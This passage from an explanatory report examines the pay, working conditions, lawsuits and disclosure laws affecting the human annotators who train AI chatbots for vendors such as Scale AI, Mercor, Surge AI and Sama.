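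If labs set the pay rate, they have more responsibility for low pay than they admit. Anthropic's standard contract leaves wages to the vendor. That may be compatible with labs setting the rate, since a lab could fix what it pays the vendor per hour and let the vendor decide how much to pass on. Handshake estimates that 60% to 70% of what clients spend goes to contractors, close to Mercor's two-thirds. On that split, a client would pay roughly $23 to $27 an hour for an annotator who earns $16. Nobody has published what Meta paid for Nova.

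Annotation work can move quickly between vendors, as it did after Meta invested in Scale in June 2025. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Scale had been handling data for Meta's competitors, so a company that Meta nearly half owned would now have access to their instructions and information about their weak points. OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale. Handshake was one of the vendors that picked up the work, and its data business grew by 1,800% in a year. Annotators on Scale's platforms could be left without tasks.

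A breach at Mercor in March 2026 exposed more of these relationships. Hackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI models, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies that used it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) added Google. So at least four rivals were buying training data from the same three-year-old company, and one attack put all of their methods at risk. Labs had left Scale to keep their data away from one competitor, but after moving to Mercor they still shared a supplier.

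Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated what the hackers might have taken. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) also revealed a project called Chordus, in which annotators taught Meta's models to check their answers against several internet sources. The people on Chordus could no longer log hours, and Mercor did not tell them exactly why, though it did look for other projects for those affected. A project lead wrote that the company was "currently reassessing the project scope". Five months earlier, Mercor had used "scope changes" to explain the end of the Instagram job, just before offering it again at lower pay. An annotator couldn't have told from either message whether the cause was a cyberattack, a pay cut or a change in the client's plans.

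The pause doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor much. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, according to Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

The hackers who breached Mercor claimed to have about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, which applicants had handed over to get work. According to a lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25 and addressed to each "Valued Expert", confirmed that the intruders had downloaded personal information. The notice offered two years of free credit monitoring and did not name any of Mercor's clients.

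## What annotators say in surveys and inquiries

Dzieza's interviews show how annotation work can go wrong. Researchers have put similar questions to hundreds of people in surveys, but these are better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. Nobody outside the vendors has a list of annotators, so researchers can't draw a random sample and have to question whoever they can find. Most surveys also mix human feedback work with content moderation, image labelling and search rating.

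### Who answers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the survey closest to the work behind American chatbots. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, with job titles ranging from "LLM evaluator" to "internet safety evaluator".

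Gonzalez-Cabello, Siddiq and colleagues (2025) recruited participants for *Fairness in crowdwork* on Amazon's MTurk. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret*, they wanted people active on several platforms, not a representative sample. Fairwork (2025), a project based at the University of Oxford and a Berlin research centre, surveyed workers to rate 16 online work platforms. Fairwork (2025) also surveyed employees at a Philippine office of the data company Appen.

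Two other surveys each cover one country. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports results from DiPLab, a research group that studies digital labour. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a small survey designed with Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | April to July 2025 | US data workers, through social media and worker networks | 160, of whom 15 also gave interviews |
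| Gonzalez-Cabello and colleagues | By 2024 | MTurk users, about a third each in the US, India and elsewhere | 934 |
| Fairwork, platform ratings | February 2024 to January 2025 | Platform users in 100 countries, mostly through the platforms themselves | 776 |
| Fairwork, Appen | November 2024 to February 2025 | Employees at one office in the Philippines | 129 |
| Raymond and colleagues | 2025–26 | Egyptian users of data work and freelance platforms | About 600 to 950, depending on the question |
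| WageIndicator | 2026 | Kenyan data workers, through their association | 57 |

A survey distributed through a union's networks probably attracts people with a grievance, as press interviews do. In the US survey, 63% of respondents often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. If annotators with that worry were three times as likely to respond as those without it, the true share would be about 36%. Nobody knows how large the skew was, and a bigger sample recruited the same way wouldn't remove it. The survey could also have undercounted worried annotators, since people working several jobs may have no time for surveys.

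Surveys that recruit on a platform miss everyone who has given up and left. Fairwork's combined figures can also give a translation company about as much weight as MTurk, because Fairwork sampled up to 70 people from each global platform and at least 30 from each regional one.

Only the Appen survey has a known response rate. Of the roughly 1,400 people who worked at the office, 9% answered. Managers emailed the invitation to everyone, but Fairwork collected replies on its own page and did not accept work email addresses. That should have helped people speak freely, though some may still have been wary.

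### Pay

Respondents to the US survey earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. The median wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. The overall median is low largely because 45% of respondents were part-time employees, so a sample with more contractors would probably have had a higher median.

The contractor figure comes from only 21 people, after the researchers excluded two with much higher pay. Excluding two people has little effect on a median, but these two may have been the kind of specialist that vendors now advertise for. The report's numbers also have some small inconsistencies, such as contractors making up 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another.

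In Egypt, respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour and about $59 a month, against a monthly minimum wage of about $147. The monthly figure is low partly because they averaged only 12.3 hours a week. At the same rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month, slightly more than the average Egyptian salary. Most respondents therefore seem to have been short of work as well as money. Raymond and colleagues also compare the $1.22 with $4.43 an hour from a 2018 survey by the International Labour Organization, but that survey covered 75 countries, so the comparison can't show that Egyptian pay has fallen.

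Appen's employees in the Philippines earned about $278 a month, which was above the legal minimum, but 57% worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. In Kenya, most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs by WageIndicator's standard.

Annotators report money worries across several countries and recruitment methods, including at an office where the employer sent out the survey, so these worries are unlikely to be just a product of union recruitment. The exact percentages are much less reliable, especially in Kenya, where 57 people answered during mass layoffs.

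### Unpaid time

Unpaid work is the best-supported complaint because researchers have measured it directly as well as asking workers about it. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plugin to time 100 MTurk workers for a week. They completed 40,903 tasks and spent 33% of their time on unpaid work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South told interviewers that 7.8 of their 22.7 hours a week (34%) were unpaid.

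The close match suggests that workers' estimates aren't wildly exaggerated. But both studies predate most of the current chatbot industry, and neither shows how much unpaid time rubric writers work today.

In the more recent US survey, two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who worked 29 hours at $15 an hour and waited another eight without pay would average $11.76 an hour, and 22% of their time would be unpaid.

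Counting training and tests would raise that share. Fifty-three percent of respondents were not paid for the tests that qualify them for a job. Training was unpaid for 56% of contractors but only 10% of full-time employees, so a worker's legal status seems to make a large difference.

Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included, 73% (about 16 people) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who already suspect a problem with their pay are more likely to make this calculation.

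### Losing work, and doing it in a hurry

In Fairwork's survey, 31% of workers had experienced non-payment and 38% had experienced late payment. Only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time, and 40% didn't know they could appeal a decision. The survey included translators and other freelancers, so these figures describe online platform work in general.

The US survey found something similar among people closer to human feedback work. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. A former Outlier worker described losing access for three months and regaining it only because a friendly manager stepped in.

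Alejandra, a worker in Peru who spoke to Fairwork, liked working through Appen at first because it paid promptly and she could apply for other projects. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, but on some days she made only $1 or $3. After Appen moved its workers to a new system in August 2024, her payments arrived late. The next month she lost access to a client's platform, and four months later she still had no proper explanation.

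Respondents in the US also complained that vendors made it hard to do the work well. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. "Regularly" here includes about once a month, but 46% said it happened at least several times a week.

About 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave. Those who failed earned nothing, which gave workers a reason to choose easy attacks, as some of Anthropic's piece-rate red-teamers did. The figures on training and time limits come from one sample, although Dzieza's interviewees also described deadlines getting shorter.

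### Disturbing material

Vendors had asked 70% of the US respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% believed they would be fired if they refused to sign. One Telus worker thought opting out might leave them with no tasks. 22% had access to online therapy, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

It is hard to tell how much of this applies to people who work on chatbots. A Telus worker described watching videos of people dying, which sounds more like content moderation. Another respondent had signed up for sensitive tasks because "someone has to train the bot". *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, also covers data workers and content moderators together.

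At Appen's office, the accounts of lasting distress came from moderators. During the assessment, Appen gave them ten extra days of paid leave and access to counselling. It also had a tool that blurred images, but moderators had to remove the blur when they couldn't judge an image through it. Annotators who test a chatbot's answers about violence may read similar material, but none of these surveys reports their exposure separately.

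### Knowledge of the client

Many of the GlobalLogic and Telus workers in the US survey knew they were working on Google products and could describe what the work involved. Of all respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

Others knew much less. An MTurk worker in Brazil told Fairwork about recording gestures on a webcam without knowing whether the videos would train an AI. An American who had labelled satellite images wondered what they were for. These are individual comments, and neither Fairwork nor AWU-CWA and TechEquity report what share of annotators know who their client is. Surveys could easily ask this, and the answers would show how widely the secrecy described by Mercor's workers applies.

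### What people like about the work

Many respondents in the US wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, particularly if they were caring for someone or had health problems. Of all respondents, 34% reported a disability. One had caught COVID three times while working on a campus and moved online to avoid a fourth infection. Others had made friends at work or enjoyed becoming good at it.

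In a survey by Gonzalez-Cabello and colleagues, only one in five MTurk users rated the platform somewhat or very unfair. About 60% did the work alongside another job. This suggests many people find the work tolerable as a sideline, though those who hated it had probably left before the survey.

Workers who relied on MTurk for their living rated it as fairer than part-timers did, even though they spent longer looking for tasks, had less time for breaks and felt more obliged to accept work. The researchers suggest that these workers may have had worse alternatives or none. If so, a high satisfaction score can partly reflect a bad job market, so a vendor can't use it as proof of good conditions.

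Of the respondents, 165 had also worked on Prolific, which was rated significantly fairer than any other platform. Prolific requires clients to pay at least $8 an hour and limits how many workers can join, so there is less competition for each task. Other vendors could copy both policies, although limiting the number of workers also shuts some people out.

Scale AI paid for a more optimistic study. According to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025), the study found that many annotators saw the work as "a stepping stone to future professional growth", and that the industry provided "earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people" but only 9,000 full-time jobs.

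Workers interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* were more likely to describe the work as a dead end. Scale has an interest in the more hopeful answer, and a union has an interest in the less hopeful one. Both could be right, because annotators may hope for a better job and not get one. A researcher would have to follow the same annotators for several years to find out how many get better jobs.

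### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork scores companies out of 10, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. In its 2025 ratings of online platforms, Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Scale's Remotasks 2 and MTurk 0. People who had used both Prolific and MTurk also thought Prolific was better.

A platform that scores zero may still meet some of Fairwork's standards. Fairwork awards a point only if it finds evidence that a company meets the standard, and a company can't earn the second point in a category without the first. Appen, for example, provided evidence of a minimum wage policy but got no credit for it because it hadn't earned the point for paying workers on time for all their work.

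A high Fairwork score can also overstate how well a company treats its workers. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 largely by rewriting its terms and policies. Workers can cite these changes in a dispute, but Fairwork cautions that someone still has to check whether they make a difference in practice.

Results also depend on how much access companies give researchers. Appen let researchers visit its Philippine office and scored 4. The data company Sama refused a site visit and a company-wide survey, so Fairwork (2025) found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Sama's score fell from 5 to 3, partly because Fairwork no longer gave points for promises the company hadn't yet kept.

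Fairwork has since become a separate non-profit that certifies companies, which gives it a reason to want their cooperation. Its *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian firm whose remote workers are mainly in Ukraine. The 2025 ratings covered 16 platforms but not Mercor, Surge AI or Handshake, so a lab can't use the ratings to compare three of the vendors it is most likely to hire.

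### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry lets workers decide what to ask. In its original inquiries, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany studied their own workplaces with the help of colleagues. They published the results in formats including essays, podcasts, comics and documentaries. The project now spans nine countries.

This method suits a secretive industry because a colleague knows which questions matter, understands the jargon and may hear things that people wouldn't tell an outside academic. The method can't reliably measure how common a problem is, and the project openly aims to change conditions as well as describe them. Its best use is to find out what a survey should ask, such as whether people turn off the clock to keep up with a deadline.

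### The missing specialists

Researchers know least about highly paid specialists, such as lawyers, doctors and bankers, although vendors have recruited them most eagerly. A few people in the US survey worked for Mercor or had a PhD, but there seems to be no independent survey of these specialists. HireArt (2026), a recruiter's pay guide, combines a survey of active workers with job advertisements and the company's own data. Job boards list only advertised rates. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance, compared with $24 at another vendor.

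These specialists may have fewer complaints, particularly if they have another salary, or they may share the generalists' frustrations, as several of the professionals in Dzieza's article did. Answers from PhD holders in the US survey suggest that qualifications don't always help. One biologist said that the vendor recruited experts but gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

Vendors could make much better surveys possible because they know who they pay. One platform in Fairwork's study gave the researchers an anonymised list of workers to contact directly. If Mercor or Surge did the same, an independent researcher could pick workers at random, include the specialists and report how many people declined to answer.

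## What court cases and disclosure laws reveal

Lawsuits are one of the few ways to get facts that labs and vendors don't publish. A vendor can refuse to give researchers a list of its annotators, for example, but a judge can order it to produce one. How reliable these facts are depends on the stage of the case. A complaint contains only the plaintiffs' allegations, and their lawyers pick the worst examples. If the case continues, each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, though judges often let companies keep this material confidential. A court makes findings only when it rules on the evidence. No American court seems to have ruled yet on whether annotators for Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor are employees.

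Vendors also sue each other. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes Scale's claim that a former executive, Eugene Ling, downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. A trial could show how vendors sell to labs, but both companies have good reason to ask the court to seal the details.

### What annotators claim against vendors

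Most of the annotators' suits allege misclassification as independent contractors. California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. If the annotators won, vendors could owe them wages for the unpaid tests and training that many describe in surveys.

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut that, a company must prove all three parts of the "ABC test", which the law firm King & Siegel sets out in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*:

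- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- **C:** the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

Part B would be the hardest for vendors to meet, because their business is selling the data that annotators make. Part A is also hard to meet when software records an annotator's screen. A lawyer with a private practice might satisfy part C, but that alone wouldn't be enough. But California exempts several licensed professions, including law, medicine and accountancy, from the ABC test and applies an older, looser test to them. Vendors might argue that a lawyer who grades a chatbot's legal answers is practising law, so the vendors' move towards specialists could help them in court.

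In the case that has gone furthest, Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale's Outlier platform, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney accuses Scale of promising $25 to $40 an hour, then using an algorithm to reduce or deny payments. McKinney also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks overran its time estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Mercor's workers described similar treatment to Dzieza, which makes these allegations more plausible but doesn't prove them.

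Scale denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement. King & Siegel report that the court gave it preliminary approval, after which class members can object before a judge makes a final decision. The settlement covers people who lived in California while working for Scale between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, including those hired through the recruiter HireArt. If legal costs took a third of the money and the rest were split equally, each person would get about $417 if 20,000 people shared it, or about $1,667 if 5,000 did.

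King & Siegel, who represent employees in similar cases, think Scale settled partly because the ABC test is so hard to meet. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the settlement doesn't decide whether the workers were employees. It may still produce a useful headcount, because lawyers normally estimate how many people are owed money when they ask a court to approve a settlement. For California, such an estimate would be much better evidence than Scale's claim of more than 700,000 graduates.

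Surge AI faces a similar suit, filed in San Francisco in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) lists Meta and OpenAI among the clients named in the case. In *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, the workers' lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm accuse Surge of demanding unpaid training and giving workers little or no control over their projects, pay, deadlines or clients. They also refer to "tens of thousands of Californians" who depend on Surge for most of their income, but they give no source for that number, which would be remarkably high for one state.

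The largest claim against Mercor is in a federal case filed in Texas in May 2026. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that Mercor is accused of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor advertises about 30,000 active workers, so the lawyers may have used the company's own figure.

| Case | Main claim | Status by late 2026 |
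|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI, December 2024 | Misclassification, unpaid wages | $12.5 million settlement, preliminary approval; Scale denies liability |
| Schuster v. Scale AI, January 2025 | Psychological harm | Allegations, no known finding |
| Agape v. Scale AI and HireArt, May 2025 | Wage theft | Allegations, no known finding |
| Class action against Surge AI, May 2025 | Misclassification, unpaid training | Allegations, no known finding |
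| Cox v. Mercor, October 2025 | Misclassification, intrusive monitoring | Allegations, no known finding |
| At least seven suits against Mercor, from April 2026 | Mishandling of personal data | Mercor denies wrongdoing |
| White v. Mercor, May 2026 | Misclassification of more than 30,000 people | Mercor asked for arbitration in June |

Complaints can also reveal the tasks vendors assigned, which confidentiality agreements usually keep secret. In the Schuster case, six Outlier workers accuse Scale of exposing them to traumatic material without adequate support. ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* describes one who allegedly had to find images for categories such as "Sex Related Crimes" and write harmful questions about them. Another claims to have answered messages from real people, including some who wanted to end their lives.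 If that is true, the vendor was using annotators for crisis work as well as model testing.

### How vendors defend themselves

*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in the Texas misclassification case to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. This defence doesn't depend on whether Mercor's workers are employees. Companies often require workers to agree to arbitration when they sign up, and to bring claims individually. An annotator owed a few hundred dollars may not find that worthwhile. Arbitration is also mostly confidential, so Mercor could win a case this way without making its pay records public.

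Workers have had less help from the federal government. Gazetteer SF reports that the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on May 9, 2025, the same day that former employee Chloe Agape sued the company. Federal law uses a different test from California's, and it keeps changing. The Department proposed another rule in 2026, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Labor Agency’s Gig Worker Flip-Flopping Weakens Rules in Court* quotes one of the firm's lawyers calling it the next point in a game of "regulatory ping pong". Gibson Dunn's *FLSA Litigation and Regulatory Update* finds that federal courts have made it harder to bring wage claims for large nationwide groups. California's courts are therefore a better prospect, but only for annotators who work in the state.

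### Whether a lab could be liable

OpenAI may already be a defendant in one of these cases. According to ComplianceHub, the plaintiffs in Cox v. Mercor accuse both Mercor and OpenAI of misclassifying AI trainers and installing intrusive monitoring software on the trainers' computers. Reports on Mercor's other cases mention OpenAI only as a customer, so OpenAI's status as a defendant should be checked against the court file.

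The defendants in another suit, filed after Mercor's data breach, include ten unnamed "John Doe LLM Companies." The contractors who brought it allege that Mercor's software captured private and confidential material from their screens, and that Mercor gave or sold it to AI developers as training data. They also point out that Mercor made them promise not to disclose other employers' secrets while running software that could record those secrets. Labs might be liable for using such data even if they did not employ the contractors, but the contractors would have to prove that Mercor passed the data on. Mercor denied wrongdoing over its handling of their data, according to a press statement reported by The Jerusalem Post.

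A lab would probably owe wages only if a court treated it as a joint employer. California's Supreme Court has held that a company can be an employer if it controls wages, hours or working conditions, even through someone else. Anthropic's standard contract makes the vendor responsible for instructing and managing workers, which would help Anthropic's defence, but a court would also look at what happened in practice. OpenAI's staff review finished tasks on Project Stagecraft, and Sacra reports that labs set pay rates. Reviewing finished work probably isn't enough by itself, since any customer may check what it bought, but setting workers' pay would be much stronger evidence of joint employment.

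California also makes some businesses share responsibility for the wages of workers that a contractor supplies. The law applies to work at the client's "premises or worksite", which covers warehouse workers more clearly than annotators who work from home. Lawyers for annotators could argue that a lab's own online platform is a worksite, but a court might well disagree.

### Sama's work for OpenAI and Meta

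Sama is an example of what can happen to workers' claims when a vendor fails. The San Francisco company, with a large workforce in Nairobi, worked for OpenAI and Meta, and workers have been trying for years to hold Meta responsible for conditions there.

In late 2021, OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama. TIME reported in January 2023 that roughly three dozen Kenyan workers had labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that could detect such text in ChatGPT's answers and in training data. The workers did not choose which of a chatbot's answers they preferred, so describing their work as RLHF is misleading.

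Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. TIME reported the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama said they received $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover benefits, managers and other costs. By either account, workers directly received a much smaller share of the client's money than the two-thirds that Mercor pays its contractors, although Mercor's contractors pay their own taxes and get no benefits.

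Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Workers described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. The company ended the work early, in February 2022, after a separate OpenAI project to collect disturbing images. In July 2023, Kenyan workers petitioned their parliament to investigate the arrangement.

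Sama's much larger contract with Meta was for Facebook content moderation rather than human feedback work, but it led Kenyan courts to consider whether a technology company can be responsible for a vendor's workers. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 after Sama closed its moderation operation.

In the second case, a labour judge issued interim orders in June 2023 that treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent, partly because Meta controlled the standards and the digital workspace. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that workers could sue Meta in Kenya. Neither decision settled whether Meta owes the moderators money. Annotators might make an argument similar to the labour judge's about a lab's platform, though an American court would not have to follow the 2023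 orders.

Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports another suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. The moderators want about $28 million in total, or more than $900,000 each. One accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't obey. These are still allegations, and the amount claimed is a poor guide to what a court will award.

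Sama continued to label data for Meta after Sama stopped moderating Facebook. HapaKenya (2026) describes an investigation by Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa into footage from Meta's smart glasses. Annotators in Nairobi reportedly saw footage of people in the bathroom, bank cards and pornography. Meta then ended a major contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 job cuts in April 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*. In TechTrends KE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026), a Sama representative said affected staff received living wages, medical cover and access to licensed counsellors.

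Seven months later, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company blamed the lawsuits against it. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but Sama had also just lost a contract that supported more than a thousand jobs.

When a vendor goes into liquidation, workers with claims compete with its other creditors for whatever is left. Unpaid wages usually get some priority, but damages for psychological harm usually don't. The moderators' best hope of being paid is to show that Meta is also responsible. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, is calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing companies.

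This problem can affect labs too. A vendor's promise to cover Anthropic's costs in a dispute with a worker is worth little if the vendor has no money. A lab that relies on vendors to keep records of wages, hours and counselling could also lose access to the evidence it needs to defend itself.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems. It applies to systems released since 2022, so it should cover most of the chatbots that annotators have worked on.

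Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compares the law's requirements with what Anthropic filed. These are the parts most likely to reveal something about annotators:

| The developer must disclose | Anthropic's answer | What it reveals about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of datasets | The public internet and third parties | No vendors by name |
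| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "Billions of tokens", with images and multimedia | Nothing, because comparisons have no separate count |
| Types of data points | Text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data | Anthropic trains on people's choices and attacks |
| When the data were collected | Data labelling continues throughout model development | The work is continuous |
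| When the datasets were first used | No dates | Nothing |

The law also requires developers to disclose:

- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- whether they bought or licensed the data;
- whether the data contain copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how they cleaned or processed the data;
- whether they used synthetic data.

For labelled data, developers must describe the types of labels, but not the people who wrote them.

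Anthropic's filing has slightly more detail about this work than the training-data passage in its 2026 system card. But Johnston argues that Anthropic did not meet the law's requirements. "Billions" poorly describes the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion, thousands of times more than a few billion. Anthropic also referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston could not find those dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest model.

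Johnston suspects that Anthropic used AI to write the filing. An AI-text detector classified all of it as machine-written, and the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". The filing's omissions matter more, but Johnston found OpenAI's and xAI's filings vague as well, and considers Anthropic's perhaps the best of the three. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that forcing the company to publish information violates its right to free speech.

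AB 2013's clause on sources could be the most useful one for annotators. If a lab buys a million comparisons from Surge, Surge is arguably the source of that data, and naming it would help workers connect their project to a model. But the law allows a "high-level summary", so a lab can argue that listing "third parties" is enough. The law also sets no penalty of its own, which gives companies less reason to be precise.

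### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template groups data by origin, with categories that include public datasets, private data from third parties, web pages, user data and synthetic data. Comparisons bought from a vendor would probably count as private third-party data, which a developer can describe in general terms. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others protect their rights, so it focuses on where content came from.

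Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators that covers the origin and main characteristics of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected them. A form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data". A regulator could reasonably expect a lab to name its vendors there, and perhaps give the size of its annotation workforce. But the form doesn't mention headcounts or wages, and the public can't read the completed version.

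These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act explicitly requires a lab to disclose how many annotators it used, what they earned or where they lived. A lab could comply with both and still reveal less about its annotators than OpenAI's researchers did about those who worked on InstructGPT in 2022.

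### Labour laws that could reach annotators

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes much closer to requiring disclosure of these facts. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to companies that organise paid work through a digital platform and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online and the company can be based outside the EU, but the worker must do the work in the EU. A vendor such as Mercor could therefore fall under the rules for an annotator in Spain but not for one in Kenya.

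When facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each country decides how to apply this rule, so annotators doing the same task in France and Poland may have different chances of being recognized as employees.

The directive also addresses the unexplained loss of access that many annotators describe. A person, not an algorithm, must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons, and workers can ask for a review. For people locked out of their accounts, these rules might help more immediately than employee status would.

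Platforms must also tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, broken down by activity and contractual status. On request, they must provide average weekly hours and average income for people who work regularly. These figures are needed to convert a vendor's headcount into full-time jobs. But the directive places this duty on platforms rather than labs, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the figures. It also doesn't require a breakdown by client, so a regulator might learn how many people in Germany work for Mercor but not how many of them train Claude.

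The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could reach workers outside Europe because it requires very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. The rights it covers include a living wage for employees and a living income for self-employed people, so using contractors as annotators wouldn't exempt a lab from this duty.

However, the EU has narrowed the directive and delayed it until July 2029. As amended, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Google and Meta are large enough to be covered, but smaller labs will be covered only if their EU turnover passes the threshold. The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue for damages, so a worker's chances in court will depend more on national law.

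In 2025, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, chose to prepare a binding convention on platform work, along with a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the final decision for their June 2026 conference. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could not be in force before mid-2027. It would help most annotators only if the countries where they live, such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, ratified and enforced it.

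## Whether it matters who the annotators are

The more a model would change if a different group of sensible people had given it feedback, the more outsiders lose by not knowing who did. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) point out in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a chatbot's answers seem to have no author, and that users can't find out who the annotators were or what biases they had.

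There is good evidence that people from different backgrounds judge the same text differently. There is less evidence that those differences carry over into the trained model, and the effects that do carry over are fairly small.

### How judgements differ between people

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, by Pei and Jurgens, describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. The participants were recruited on Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one of the four tasks, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Pei and Jurgens then estimated how much ratings of the same comments differed between demographic groups.

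Black participants gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than white participants, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Education had no clear effect on these ratings, but it did matter in the other tasks. People with a college degree rated the same emails about 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school, and people with a graduate degree did slightly better on a reading test with right answers. A lab that reported only its balance of men and women could therefore leave out the characteristics that mattered most for a task.

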